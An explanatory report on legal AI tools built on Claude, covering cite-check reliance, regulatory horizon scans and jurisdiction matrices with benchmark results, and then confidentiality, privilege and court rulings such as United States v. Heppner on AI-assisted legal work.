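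The tests give some reason to expect problems. If a tool reports that a page "expressly states" the claim, a busy lawyer may read the explanation and skip the page, in which case a wrong explanation could be worse than none. But a tool that catches a misprint that several readers of the brief missed is clearly useful, so the overall effect could be good or bad.

LLRX's *I Tested Claude for Word on Some Classic Litigator Tasks* describes one practitioner's informal trial of Claude in Microsoft Word. The author found that it seemed to need less supervision for cite-checking and similar work than Claude on the web or Claude Code. The trial gives a useful first impression, but it included only four tests, and a tool that rarely makes mistakes can easily make none in so few.

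A law firm could run a better test by planting errors in some old briefs, having some lawyers check them with Cite check and others without it, and comparing what each group misses. The briefs should include errors that Cite check is known to overlook. If the lawyers using the tool miss more of those than the others do, they are probably relying on it too much.

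## How regulations are mapped by date and by jurisdiction

Unlike a cite check, which examines citations already in a brief, a horizon scan requires compiling a list of laws. The hardest mistakes to notice are omissions from that list.

### From a business description to a timeline

Suppose the café chain from the contract examples has branches in Ireland and California and uses software to filter job applications. With the Regulatory horizon scan, its lawyer would get a timeline in four steps:

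1. The lawyer describes what the company does and where it operates.
2. Claude looks for upcoming laws and regulations and places them on a timeline, grouped by topic. For the café chain, the topics might be food labelling, wages and AI.
3. Claude scores each measure for its impact on the business and ranks them.
4. Claude links each entry to an official source, where the lawyer can check the date and who has to comply.

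A good description covers the company's staff, data and software as well as what it sells. If the lawyer writes only "cafés in Ireland and California", Claude has little reason to look for rules on AI. But if the chain uses software to filter job applications, it would want the relevant rules from the European Union's AI Act on its timeline, because the Act lists that use as high-risk.

Anthropic describes the finished timeline in some detail but doesn't explain the search behind it or list the legislatures and regulators that Claude checks. One of the connectors from May, Legal Data Hunter, covers more than 31 million documents from over 160 jurisdictions, according to Anthropic, including consolidated EU law (the current text of each law, with later amendments merged in). That helps with laws that have already passed, but a horizon scan also needs bills and draft rules. Harvey is a little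 more specific about its own horizon scanning product, which it says draws on more than 12,000 sources. Those may not include every regulator a company cares about, but the company can ask Harvey whether they do.

Anthropic doesn't explain how Claude calculates the impact score either. The score could reflect the cost of complying, the size of the fines or the chance that a bill will pass, and a measure can rate high on one of these and low on another. A rule that will certainly cost the café chain €50,000 has the same expected cost as a bill with a 10% chance of costing it €500,000. But the chain needs a budget and a project plan for the rule, and someone to follow the debate on the bill. A lawyer should therefore ask Claude to give the reasons for each score and to keep likelihood separate from cost.

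It is also unclear whether the timeline updates automatically or, like the stored answers in a contract table, stays the same until Claude repeats the research. Claude Cowork can run scheduled tasks, and Anthropic gives a weekly sweep for regulatory updates as an example. A team could schedule a task to look for changes, but would need to test whether the results appear in the timeline.

### The plugin that watches regulators' feeds

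According to Lawve, the Regulatory Legal plugin from May starts with a setup interview, in which the team names the regulators it watches, connects the company's policy folder and defines what counts as "material", or important enough to report. Claude then checks the regulators' feeds every week, or every day when a lot is changing, and writes a digest of the material items.

| | Regulatory horizon scan | Regulatory Legal plugin |
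|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A description of the business and where it operates | A list of regulators, the company's policies and a threshold |
| Sources | Not specified, but each entry links to an official one | The Federal Register, regulators' own feeds and CourtListener |
| Selection | An impact score | The team's threshold |
| Schedule | Not specified | Weekly or daily |
| Result | A timeline by topic | A digest, a list of gaps in company policies and a list of comment deadlines |

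The Federal Register is the US government's daily journal of proposed and final rules. It doesn't cover state legislatures or foreign governments, so the café chain would need other feeds for California and Ireland.

The plugin can also compare a new rule with the company's policies. If a rule required the café chain to keep job applications for three years and its policy was to delete them after one, Claude should report the gap. It can then draft a revised policy for a lawyer to review, and it keeps the gap on a list until someone closes it. If the team hasn't connected its policy folder, Claude can compare the rule only with text that someone pastes in.

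Lawve calls the filtering the main value of the plugin, because almost any publication by a regulator is technically a change. But the filter can also hide an important measure, since the digest wouldn't normally show anything that comes from a source outside the watchlist or falls below the threshold. A team could check whether the threshold is too strict by lowering it for one week and reading everything that comes through, but this wouldn't reveal a regulator that nobody thought to add. The horizon scan might be better at finding missing regulators because it starts from the business, and a company could reasonably use both.

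### One question across several jurisdictions

The Jurisdiction survey matrix has a cell for each state or country the lawyer names. Each cell gives an answer of yes, no or conditional and links to the law behind it. One topic Anthropic gives as an example is data breach notice rules. A company that has lost customers' data needs to know whom to tell and how quickly, as well as whether it must give notice at all.

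The label "conditional" can also hide differences between jurisdictions. *CrossLex* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 16-year-old who buys a paid online membership. In China, the contract may depend on a guardian's approval. In California, the minor may be able to cancel it. In Germany, it may need the consent of the minor's legal representative, before or after the purchase. "Conditional" could be correct in all three cells, but a company selling memberships might need a different sign-up process in each place.

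The wording of a statute can also lead to a wrong answer. Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, reproduce several state laws on benefits that are easy to misread:

| State | Question | Tempting answer | What the statute provides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah | If the state overpaid someone by mistake, does it waive repayment? | Yes | The person has to repay the benefits regardless of fault. The state only gives up its legal fees and costs. |
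| Vermont | To get extended benefits, must a worker's total wages be at least 1.5 times those in the best quarter? | Yes | This applied only to benefit years starting between January 1988 and March 1993. Wages now have to exceed 40 times the weekly benefit. |
| California | When can the state waive repayment? | Only for financial hardship | It can also do so when the person wasn't at fault and repayment would be unfair, or when an employer induced the overpayment. |

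A link would help with all three, but only if the lawyer reads far enough. Vermont's old rule appears in the paragraph just before its replacement. The California answer came from the US Department of Labor's comparison of state laws.

The Utah section may be the wrong law. Afane and colleagues use it to answer a question about unemployment insurance, but its text refers to public assistance fraud and medical benefits. This suggests it mainly governs welfare payments, so a lawyer should check Utah's unemployment law before relying on the answer.

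As with the missing transfer clause in the freight contract, there may be nothing to link to for a "no", so the lawyer has to repeat the search. It would help if the table listed, for each "no", what Claude had searched.

### Three missing laws out of thirty

The matrix has a cell for every state the lawyer named, but a timeline has no empty space to show that a law is missing. If 30 upcoming measures apply to the café chain and the scan has a recall of 90%, the timeline will show 27 of them on average. The lawyer can click all 27 links and correct every date without learning about the other three.

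If the scan's misses were independent, it would find all 30 measures only about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰). It would need recall of almost 98% to have an even chance of finding them all.

A second list can help estimate how many measures the timeline is missing. Suppose the café chain's outside law firm draws up its own list of 20 measures, and 18 of them are also on the timeline. The scan found 90% of the firm's list, so its recall may be about 90% overall. If so, the timeline's 27 entries are part of a total of about 27 ÷ 0.9 = 30 measures. The lawyer can add the two that only the firm found, which leaves about one missing from both lists.

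This estimate assumes that the two lists have unrelated gaps. If Claude and the law firm both rely on well-known government websites, they may overlook the same local ordinances. If they both missed six, the true total would be 36 and the scan's recall would be 75%, but the calculation would still give a total of 30 and a recall of 90%. The second list should therefore come from a different kind of source, such as a trade association or the manager of a local branch.

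### How the AI Act's dates moved

The café chain's hiring software also shows how quickly a correct timeline can go out of date. The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules were due to apply in stages up to 2 August 2027, according to the Council of the EU (2026). The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software, were due to apply on 2 August 2026.

The European Commission proposed changes on 19 November 2025. The Council document mentions delays in preparing the technical standards that should give companies practical ways to meet the high-risk rules. The Council adopted the changes on 29 June 2026, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* is dated 8 July and appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July, nine days before the old deadline.

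| Part of the AI Act | Original date | Date after the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Most remaining rules | 2 August 2026 | No change |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems built into products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| A new prohibited practice | None | 2 December 2026 |

Leaseurope, which represents the leasing industry, gives the two new high-risk dates but says both replace 2 August 2026. The original deadline for systems built into products was 2 August 2027. This small error in an otherwise accurate notice is a good reason to prefer links to official sources.

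A timeline made in early November 2025 would have correctly shown 2 August 2026 as the deadline for hiring software. From 19 November, a careful timeline would have kept that date and noted that a proposal might change it. According to *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, by the law firm White & Case, the EU fast-tracked these changes so they would take effect before the old deadline. The same package's changes to data protection and cybersecurity laws were still being negotiated when the firm wrote. A scan should mark each measure as proposed, adopted or in force, because measures proposed together can progress at very different speeds.

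A company that kept the old date would have prepared for the high-risk rules 16 months early, which is expensive but legal. Missing the new prohibition could be worse. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* gives its start date as 2 December 2026. A timeline built from the 2024 text would have no entry for it, so checking the existing dates wouldn't reveal the omission.

An official link doesn't fully solve the problem of outdated dates. An online copy of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), the original AI Act, still lists 2 August 2027 as the date for the last part of the rules. A lawyer who checked an outdated timeline against that copy would find that the dates matched. The link should go to the consolidated text, or to both the original and the amendment.

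### STARA and the value of reading everything

Nobody appears to have published a test of how many laws Anthropic's horizon scan or jurisdiction matrix finds. The closest evidence comes from tests of statutory surveys, which collect every law on a subject. These tests are more relevant to the matrix than to the horizon scan because they cover enacted laws but not bills or draft rules.

Such surveys are difficult for people too. In 1982, the US Justice Department tried to count the federal crimes, and after two years its lawyers could only estimate that there were about 3,000. Surani, Gailmard and colleagues built the Statutory Research Assistant (STARA) at Stanford to do these surveys, and they describe it in *What Is the Law?* (2025). STARA splits a legal code into small provisions and adds the context each one needs, such as definitions from other sections and the opening words of a list.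 A broad keyword filter removes clearly irrelevant provisions. A language model then reads each remaining provision and decides whether it belongs in the survey.

The researchers compared STARA's results with three lists that people had already made:

| Survey | Known items | New items found | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal crimes | 1,469 | 514 | 98% | 99.8% |
| Reports that agencies owe Congress | 1,449 | 5,365 | 96% | 99.5% |
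| San Francisco city commissions | 111 | 33 | 94% | 100% |

For crimes and reports, the table counts sections of the US Code, and a section may contain more than one item. The precision figures come from hand checks of only 50 results per survey. Recall is the share of the human-made list that STARA found, so it depends on the same assumption as the café chain's second list. Surani and colleagues acknowledge that STARA and human researchers both use keyword filters and may therefore miss some of the same provisions.

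They also asked three commercial AI tools to list all federal crimes and reported the best of three attempts. Google's Deep Research found 14% of the known crimes, Westlaw's AI Jurisdictional Surveys found 7%, and OpenAI's Deep Research found 4%. Westlaw's tool also produced 121 provisions that don't exist. The tools probably weren't designed to find more than a thousand statutes in one request. They also date from early 2025, and newer systems may do much better.

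The design of these tools matters more than their ranking. The commercial tools select relevant documents and summarise them, which can produce a good report but a poor list. STARA goes through the code provision by provision. Even without the added context, it found 99% of the known crimes, though only 58% of its results were correct. The context mostly helped the model reject provisions that only looked like crimes.

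STARA searched San Francisco's code and 15,833 city resolutions in 20 minutes, for less than a dollar of computing. The researchers estimated that a person would need at least eight hours. Claude could similarly read an entire code if it had the full text, but Anthropic hasn't specified whether Claude builds the matrix this way or by searching for a few promising laws in each state.

### LaborBench and its faulty answer key

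LaborBench tests whether AI can compare laws across the United States. About half a dozen Department of Labor lawyers spend roughly six months updating a 200-page comparison of state unemployment insurance laws. *AI for Statutory Simplification* (Hariri and Ho, 2025) created LaborBench by turning the tables in that comparison into questions about individual states, such as whether people can have state income tax withheld from their benefits.

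Five models from 2024, including Claude 3.5 Haiku, answered the yes-or-no questions. In the main comparison, they got 54% right from memory and 66% when a search system supplied relevant laws. Search mainly improved recall, which rose from 52% to 81%. Precision rose only from 45% to 57%, so the models still often answered yes when the law didn't support it.

The model didn't always use the right law when the search found it. Hariri and Ho checked 30 answers by hand, and the right law was among the five search results in 93% of them, but the model cited it in only 73%. The sample was small and the models were older, but a matrix could easily have the same fault and link to a real law that doesn't answer the question.

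Afane and colleagues later put 1,647 yes-or-no questions to STARA and to the survey tools from Westlaw and LexisNexis:

| Tool | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Westlaw AI | 58% | 50% | 91% |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 69% | 29% |
| STARA | 83% | 76% | 87% |
| STARA after corrections | 92% | 94% | 89% |

The two commercial tools failed in opposite ways. Westlaw AI found most of the laws, but half of its "yes" answers were wrong. Lexis+ AI gave far fewer wrong "yes" answers but overlooked about seven in ten of the laws. Its 64% accuracy is less impressive than it looks. The published error counts imply that only about 40% of the correct answers were "yes", so a tool that always answered "no" would have scored about 60%. (The study reports 50% for a tool that always answers "yes", which doesn't fit those counts.)

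Westlaw's tool was at a clear disadvantage because it accepted only 300 characters, so the researchers had to cut the background that explained each question. Lexis+ AI accepted 5,000 characters, but its answers depended on how many states it had to cover. The researchers repeated 24 questions for three states at a time instead of all of them, and 12 answers changed. Accuracy on those questions rose from 66% to 83%. Users of Anthropic's matrix could likewise ask about a few states separately and compare the answers with the full table.

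STARA's score was corrected after the researchers looked up the laws behind 181 "yes" answers that appeared to be wrong. In 135 of those cases, STARA was right and the Labor Department's lawyers had missed the provision. The department had listed ten states that had, or whose laws allowed, programmes letting unemployed people start a business while receiving benefits. STARA found nine of those states and five more. In Michigan, the department had missed nine provisions across 31 questions.

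By these figures, the lawyers' recall was roughly 83% and STARA's was 89%, measured against all the laws that either identified. An AI survey can therefore improve on careful human work without being complete, and a survey done by hand can't be relied on to include every law.

The correction also favours STARA because the researchers checked all of its apparent false alarms but only a sample of those from the commercial tools. The 92% therefore isn't directly comparable with the other scores. In that sample, which covered three questions, the Labor Department was wrong about seven of STARA's nine apparent false alarms, three of Lexis+ AI's eight and five of Westlaw AI's 47. Some of the researchers also helped build STARA. Nobody systematically rechecked the answers where STARA and the department both found nothing, so a law that both missed would still count as a correct "no".

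Other tools could share STARA's gaps. Two of the 40 question types accounted for 24 of its 69 misses, probably because some states used wording that the keyword filter didn't recognise. STARA also searched only statutes, so it couldn't find the rules on part-time work that Utah, Oregon and Nevada have in regulations or policy documents. A lawyer using the matrix should specify whether regulations and official guidance count, and whether to include old rules that are still in the code.

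STARA took about 50 minutes on one question across 50 states, running four searches at once. RegLab, the Stanford group behind STARA, says in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that the material STARA can now search includes federal regulations and the codes of all 50 states.

### Right rule, wrong state

A model can also give a real rule from the wrong jurisdiction. Feng (2026), in *Right Number, Wrong State?*, asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol for three income limits in Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people with low incomes, for each of the 50 states and Washington, D.C. Each model answered all 153 questions twice without looking anything up.

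Claude was right 59% of the time on income limits for pregnant women, 48% for infants and 21% for parents. On 10 of the 153 questions, it gave another state's current figure both times. When asked about Indiana, for example, it gave Kentucky's limit of 218% of the federal poverty level. GPT-5.6 Sol made this mistake on 25 questions. Claude's more common mistake was to give an outdated figure from the right state, which it did both times on 22 questions.

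A figure from the wrong state can look identical to an outdated figure from the right one. Claude gave 41% as the limit for parents in Oklahoma, which matches both Iowa's current figure and Oklahoma's figure from 2018. Feng counted an answer as another state's only after ruling out the right state's figures back to 2018. Without any such check, Feng would have counted 37 of Claude's answers as other states' figures instead of 10.

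Feng ran Claude at its lowest effort setting and without sources, so these error rates shouldn't apply to a matrix with a good legal database. They show what could happen if Claude filled a cell from memory. The plugins mark citations that come from memory for checking, and a similar warning would be useful in the matrix.

Yang and colleagues tested the same weakness across China, California and Germany. Claude Opus 4.8 correctly answered 98% of questions about a single legal system. When asked to match several possible conclusions to the right legal systems, it got every match right 87% of the time, compared with 44% for GPT-5.6. The size of that gap is hard to interpret because Yang and colleagues kept a question only if three other models, including GPT-5.5, had agreed on the answer. This probably made the questions about a single legal system easier, and it makes GPT-5.6's low score on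 the matching questions seem odd. Differences in the instructions or scoring may partly explain that score.

The citations were weaker for every model. On the matching questions, Claude scored about 52 out of 100 on a measure that combines the precision and recall of its legal sources. Supplying documents from a search helped only to a limited extent.

In the LaborBench test, STARA cited the wrong state's law twice even though it had the text of every state's unemployment law. Lawyers can catch such errors quickly by checking the state's name on the linked page before they read the rule.

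## Confidentiality and privilege when legal work runs through Claude

Most of the legal artifacts work on clients' own documents, which lawyers have to keep confidential. In the United States, three sets of rules protect this material:

| | What it covers | What it guards against | How a client usually loses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty of confidentiality | All information about the client's case, whatever its source | The lawyer revealing it | By giving informed consent |
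| Attorney-client privilege | Confidential communications between client and lawyer for legal advice | A court or opponent demanding it | By sharing it with an outsider |
| Work-product protection | Material prepared for a lawsuit | An opponent demanding it | By sharing it with an opponent, or in a way likely to reach one |

The duty of confidentiality is a rule of professional conduct, and Best Lawyers calls it far broader than privilege. Privilege is easier to lose than either confidentiality or work-product protection. In *Warner v. Gilbarco, Inc.*, federal magistrate judge Patti (2026) in Michigan explained that voluntarily disclosing information to an outsider generally ends privilege but doesn't by itself end work-product protection.

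Suppose the café chain from the earlier examples is thinking of suing its freight company, and the chain's law firm writes a memo on the chances of winning. All three protections apply to the memo, but only the duty of confidentiality applies to the freight contract, because the freight company already has a copy.

### One memo, from the firm's files to the client

The firm keeps the memo in iManage, a document store. A lawyer wants to put the memo's main points on a matter board and share the board with the chain.

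| Step | Who could newly gain access | What limits this |
|---|---|---|
| Claude reads the memo through a connector | Anthropic's systems and, in rare cases, its reviewers | Anthropic's contract with the firm |
| Claude writes a summary on the board | Colleagues who can open the board but not the memo | The board's sharing settings |
| The firm invites the client | The client's staff, and anyone else an editor invites | The roles the firm gives them |
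| Someone turns on a public link | Anyone who has the link | Administrators can block public links |
| The freight company demands the material in court | The freight company | Privilege and work-product protection |

According to Anthropic's deployment guide, connectors to document stores follow each user's permissions for every matter and folder. As with the contract table, those permissions don't carry over to a summary on the board.

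Sharing the board with the client normally doesn't waive privilege, because the advice is meant for the client. If the firm also invites the chain's outside accountant, the chain could lose privilege in the advice on the board. Work-product protection would probably survive, since the accountant isn't an opponent. A lawyer who only needs to show deadlines to the client can avoid the problem by leaving the advice off the board.

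### Training, retention and human review

Anthropic's terms depend on the plan:

| | Individual plans | Team | Enterprise | Claude Platform, for building applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does Anthropic train on the content? | It depends on the user's setting | Not by default | Not by default | Not by default |
| How long does Anthropic keep it? | Consumer terms apply | Anthropic's pages differ on whether administrators can choose | Administrators choose, with a minimum of 30 days | 30 days as standard, or no retention for some models and functions |

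GC AI's *Claude Legal AI* dates the setting for individual plans to August 2025 and advises checking it before entering anything sensitive. GC AI sells a competing legal product, but the advice is sound. A lawyer who practises alone might well have an individual plan.

Anthropic's documentation is inconsistent about retention. *Using Claude for Legal Work*, Anthropic's guidance on privilege, says administrators of Claude for Work can set the retention period, while the product page mentions only Enterprise administrators. In the deployment guide, one answer offers Enterprise customers zero retention for Claude.ai and Cowork, but the next says this is impossible because both products need to store conversations. The second answer is more believable because it gives a reason, but a firm should get the retention terms in its contract.

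Even on the Claude Platform, a firm may have to choose between the strongest model and zero data retention, because Anthropic keeps prompts and answers for 30 days on its most capable models where safety monitoring requires it.

A lawyer may also worry that Anthropic's staff will read a client's files. Anthropic says that people can see retained data only if automated systems flag it for potential harm. A small group of reviewers works under confidentiality obligations, and Anthropic logs each time they read data. Some customers can retrieve that log. These limits are substantial, but some kinds of practice are probably more exposed than others. For example, a criminal defence file about a bomb plot seems more likely to be flagged than a lease.

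Firms can hold their own encryption keys or use Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud, but Anthropic says neither option turns off its safety monitoring. The cloud option also excludes Claude.ai and Cowork, which Anthropic hosts itself. A firm that insists on keeping everything in its own cloud would probably have to build its own version of the artifacts.

Deleting data quickly can make it harder to meet disclosure requirements. Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) reports a federal judge's ruling about an expert witness whose team had used AI to choose which documents she reviewed. The judge held that the federal rules required disclosure of the prompts as part of the basis for her opinions, but nobody had kept a complete record of them. A 30-day retention period could cause the same problem unless the team saves its prompts elsewhere.

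### Ethical walls

An ethical wall separates lawyers in one firm whose clients' interests conflict. Suppose the café chain's law firm hires a lawyer who used to represent the freight company. In many places the firm can keep the chain as a client if it blocks the new lawyer's access to the case files and forbids colleagues to discuss the case with that lawyer.

In its launch post, Anthropic promises "sharing settings that ensure privacy and support ethical walls between teams". Several documented settings fit that description. Artifacts are private by default, Enterprise customers can share them with chosen groups, and an audit log records the sharing. Connectors also preserve any ethical wall the firm has already set up in its document store.

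These settings let an artifact's owner exclude the new lawyer, but a wall also has to stop colleagues from giving that lawyer access, whether by mistake or on purpose. Before relying on Anthropic's promise, a firm should ask whether an administrator can block such sharing, then test the block by trying to share a dummy artifact across the wall. Firms that still have live artifacts because of their strict data settings should take particular care, since any colleague with the link can open one.

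A matter board that lists every open matter can breach an ethical wall without showing any documents, because the list alone may reveal the name of a company that one client secretly plans to buy.

The ABA's Formal Opinion 512 also warns that an AI tool that learns from what lawyers enter could reveal one client's information to a lawyer who is screened from that client's matter. Anthropic's policy of not training on business customers' content addresses that risk well, but it doesn't stop someone from sharing a page with the wrong people.

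### United States v. Heppner

In October 2025 a grand jury in New York charged Bradley Heppner, a company executive, with fraud that allegedly cost investors more than $150 million. FBI agents searched his home and seized about 31 documents recording his conversations with Claude. Heppner had used Claude to outline his defence after learning he was the target of the investigation. He had entered information from his lawyers and later gave them the results, but they had not told him to use Claude.

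In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), Judge Jed Rakoff ruled that prosecutors could read the documents. He gave three reasons why attorney-client privilege didn't apply:

- Claude isn't a lawyer. Rakoff wrote that this alone was enough to defeat the claim.
- The conversations weren't confidential. Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to train on them and to disclose data to third parties, including government regulators.
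- Heppner wasn't using Claude to get legal advice. Rakoff thought this was perhaps a closer call, because Heppner's lawyers said he had meant to discuss the results with them.

Heppner didn't make the documents privileged by giving them to his lawyers afterwards. According to a footnote, if he typed in privileged advice from his lawyers, he waived the privilege in that information by sharing it with Claude and Anthropic. A client who pastes a lawyer's email into a chatbot to get a simpler explanation could waive privilege in the same way.

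Work-product protection failed too, because Heppner's lawyers hadn't asked for the documents and the documents didn't reflect their strategy when he made them. Rakoff acknowledged that an earlier decision in the same court had protected material a party prepared without a lawyer's direction, but he disagreed with that decision.

The ruling left open whether privilege would apply if Heppner's lawyers had directed him to use Claude. Rakoff wrote that Claude might then arguably have functioned like a trained professional acting as the lawyers' agent, and privilege can cover such agents. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) lists other questions he left open, including whether the law protects a lawyer's own use of AI and whether a non-public tool would change the result.

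Anthropic emphasises that the case involved a consumer account and no direction from a lawyer. Better contract terms would answer Rakoff's point about confidentiality, but Claude isn't a lawyer on any plan. Bloomberg Government's *Heppner Shows Attorney-Client Privilege’s Fragility in AI Era* (2026) argues that the reasoning extends to some business products that let non-lawyers ask legal questions.

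Anthropic's intake tool does this when it answers a salesperson's question without passing it to a lawyer. The company could argue that its lawyers wrote the guidance behind the answer and that the tool acts for them. Bloomberg Government recommends setting up legal chatbots as agents of counsel, with lawyers overseeing them, which would strengthen that argument. None of the rulings discussed here addresses it.

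Commentators disagree about the decision. Curl and Kshirsagar (2026), in *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, call it flawed and argue that it would take privilege away from a defendant who used an AI translator. Rakoff's footnote on waiver makes that reading plausible, at least if the defendant used a public tool without a lawyer's direction. The NDNY Federal Court Bar Association's *Gen-AI Functions as an Interlocutor* defends the privilege ruling on the grounds that someone using generative AI is taking part in a conversation.

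### Other rulings on people who use AI themselves

Patti reached the opposite result on the day Rakoff announced his decision in court, a week before Rakoff published his reasons. Sohyon Warner was suing a company without a lawyer, and the company asked for everything about her use of AI in the lawsuit. Patti refused, writing that ChatGPT and similar programs "are tools, not persons", so using one didn't disclose her work to an opponent.

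In *Morgan v. V2X, Inc.*, Dominguez Braswell (2026) also protected the work of a man without a lawyer. She noted that the federal rule for civil cases covers material prepared by a party as well as by a lawyer, whereas *Heppner* was a criminal case. She also compared AI tools to Gmail, whose users keep some privacy even though Google stores their messages. But the man had to name any AI tool he had used with the other side's confidential information, because he hadn't shown that the name would reveal his strategy.

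In *Assini v. Hayward*, a New York state judge blocked subpoenas to an AI provider for a self-represented defendant's prompts and uploads and the AI's answers, according to National Law Review's *New York Court Recognizes Work-Product Protection for AI Prompts and Outputs* (2026). The case shows that an opponent may seek these records from the AI company instead of the user.

Rulings are less consistent for people who have a lawyer but use AI on their own. Foley & Lardner's *Texas Business Court Weighs In on Discoverability of AI Prompts* (2026) describes *Tate Group Automotive v. Legacy Automotive Capital*, in which a judge protected most of a non-lawyer's ChatGPT conversations and expressly rejected Rakoff's reasoning. A Massachusetts judge, however, agreed with Rakoff. Epstein Becker Green's *Powerful Tool, but Not an Attorney* explains that Earl Shealy had his romantic partner put a letter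 and some transaction documents into ChatGPT to draft a reply. He had a lawyer for the transaction but didn't consult them about this, and the judge refused to protect the results.

| Case | Who used AI | Did the court protect the material? |
|---|---|---|
| *Warner* (federal, Michigan) | A plaintiff without a lawyer | Yes |
| *Morgan* (federal, Colorado) | A plaintiff without a lawyer | Yes, but not the name of the tool |
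| *Assini* (state, New York) | A defendant without a lawyer | Yes |
| *Tate Group* (state, Texas) | A party with a lawyer, acting alone | Mostly |
| *Heppner* (federal, New York) | A defendant with a lawyer, acting alone | No |
| *Shealy* (state, Massachusetts) | The partner of a party with a lawyer | No |

*Your Protective Order Wasn't Written for ChatGPT*, from ACEDS, an association of e-discovery specialists, warns against relying on *Tate Group* outside Texas. It attributes the result to the word "party" in the Texas rule and calls that wording an outlier. The warning is sensible, but the explanation seems too strong because the federal civil rule also covers material prepared by a party, as Dominguez Braswell noted. A federal judge in a civil case could therefore reach the same result.

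A client with a lawyer should still ask the lawyer before using AI on a dispute. Asking takes little effort, and both courts that refused protection relied on the fact that no lawyer had directed the use of AI.

### When the lawyer uses Claude

A law firm using Claude for a client is in a different position. Anthropic writes that the decisions since *Heppner* protect AI use by lawyers as well as by people without lawyers, but the four it names, *Warner*, *Morgan*, *Tate Group* and *Assini*, all appear to be about litigants using AI themselves.

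The argument for protecting lawyers' work is still strong. A lawyer's draft for a lawsuit is work product even under Rakoff's narrow definition, because a lawyer prepared it. Anthropic compares itself to the translators, court reporters and document-review companies that lawyers already use under confidentiality agreements. It also recommends that a lawyer visibly direct the work, which is good advice. A record of who asked Claude to do what would help prove later that a lawyer did so.

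The protection is less certain for deals and everyday advice. Work-product protection generally requires a lawsuit or the prospect of one, so a firm reviewing contracts for a merger has to rely on privilege, which is easier to lose. Anthropic acknowledges this difference and that none of the decisions it cites came from an appeals court.

Documents from the other side raise a separate problem. Courts often issue protective orders, which limit what each side may do with the other's confidential documents. In *Morgan*, Dominguez Braswell barred both sides from putting such documents into an AI tool unless the provider's contract meets these conditions:

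- The provider may not store or use the documents to train or improve its model.
- The provider may disclose them to others only where the service requires it, and those others must accept equally strict obligations.
- The user can have them deleted on request.

The user also has to keep written proof of these terms. Dominguez Braswell recognised that her order would rule out most free and cheap AI tools, which puts people without lawyers at a disadvantage.

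Anthropic says it built its commercial terms around the line drawn in *Morgan*. The ban on training fits that line well as long as the firm keeps the default. Whether the deletion terms fit is less clear, because a firm would need to know whether it can have a document removed from the 30-day safety store before the 30 days end.

*Jeffries v. Harcros Chemicals Results in Case-Specific Ban on Open-Loop AI Tools* (Smith, 2026) reports that another court barred "open-loop" AI tools for all discovery material in one case, in favour of secure, closed systems. In *Tate Group*, the court required the company to identify every document from the lawsuit that it had put into ChatGPT. A lawyer should therefore read the protective order before turning on a connector to a litigation database, and keep a list of what Claude reads.

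### Client consent and one firm's policy

Formal Opinion 512 requires a client's informed consent before a lawyer enters information about the case into an AI tool that learns from its users' input. The lawyer has to explain why the firm wants to use the tool, what information it would disclose and how that could harm the client; a standard sentence in the engagement letter isn't enough.

A Team or Enterprise account with training turned off removes the main reason for that requirement. The lawyer still has to assess the risk of disclosure, and local rules may be stricter. Katten's *ABA Weighs In on Generative AI Use in Legal Practice* quotes a Florida opinion that recommends consent whenever a third-party AI program would receive confidential information, which would include Claude on any plan. Asking for consent is also a good way to learn whether a client has its own rules about AI.

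Hanson Bridgett (2026), a California firm with more than 200 lawyers, described its safeguards when it gave Claude to all its lawyers and professional staff in June. It has a written policy on AI use, limits on what information people may enter, business-level data protection and ongoing internal review of Claude's work. Its IT, operations and risk management teams developed the guidelines, and the framework was in place before the rollout. Brad Hise, its risk management partner, said AI "does not replace professional judgment or attorney responsibility".

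The order of events is encouraging, because a firm can't take back information that its lawyers entered before it had a policy. But the announcement doesn't specify which information is off limits or whether the firm asks clients for consent, so a client would have to ask. The rollout came almost five months before the artifact gallery, so a policy written for chats and drafts may need new rules on who can share an artifact outside the firm and who removes the client's access when the case ends.
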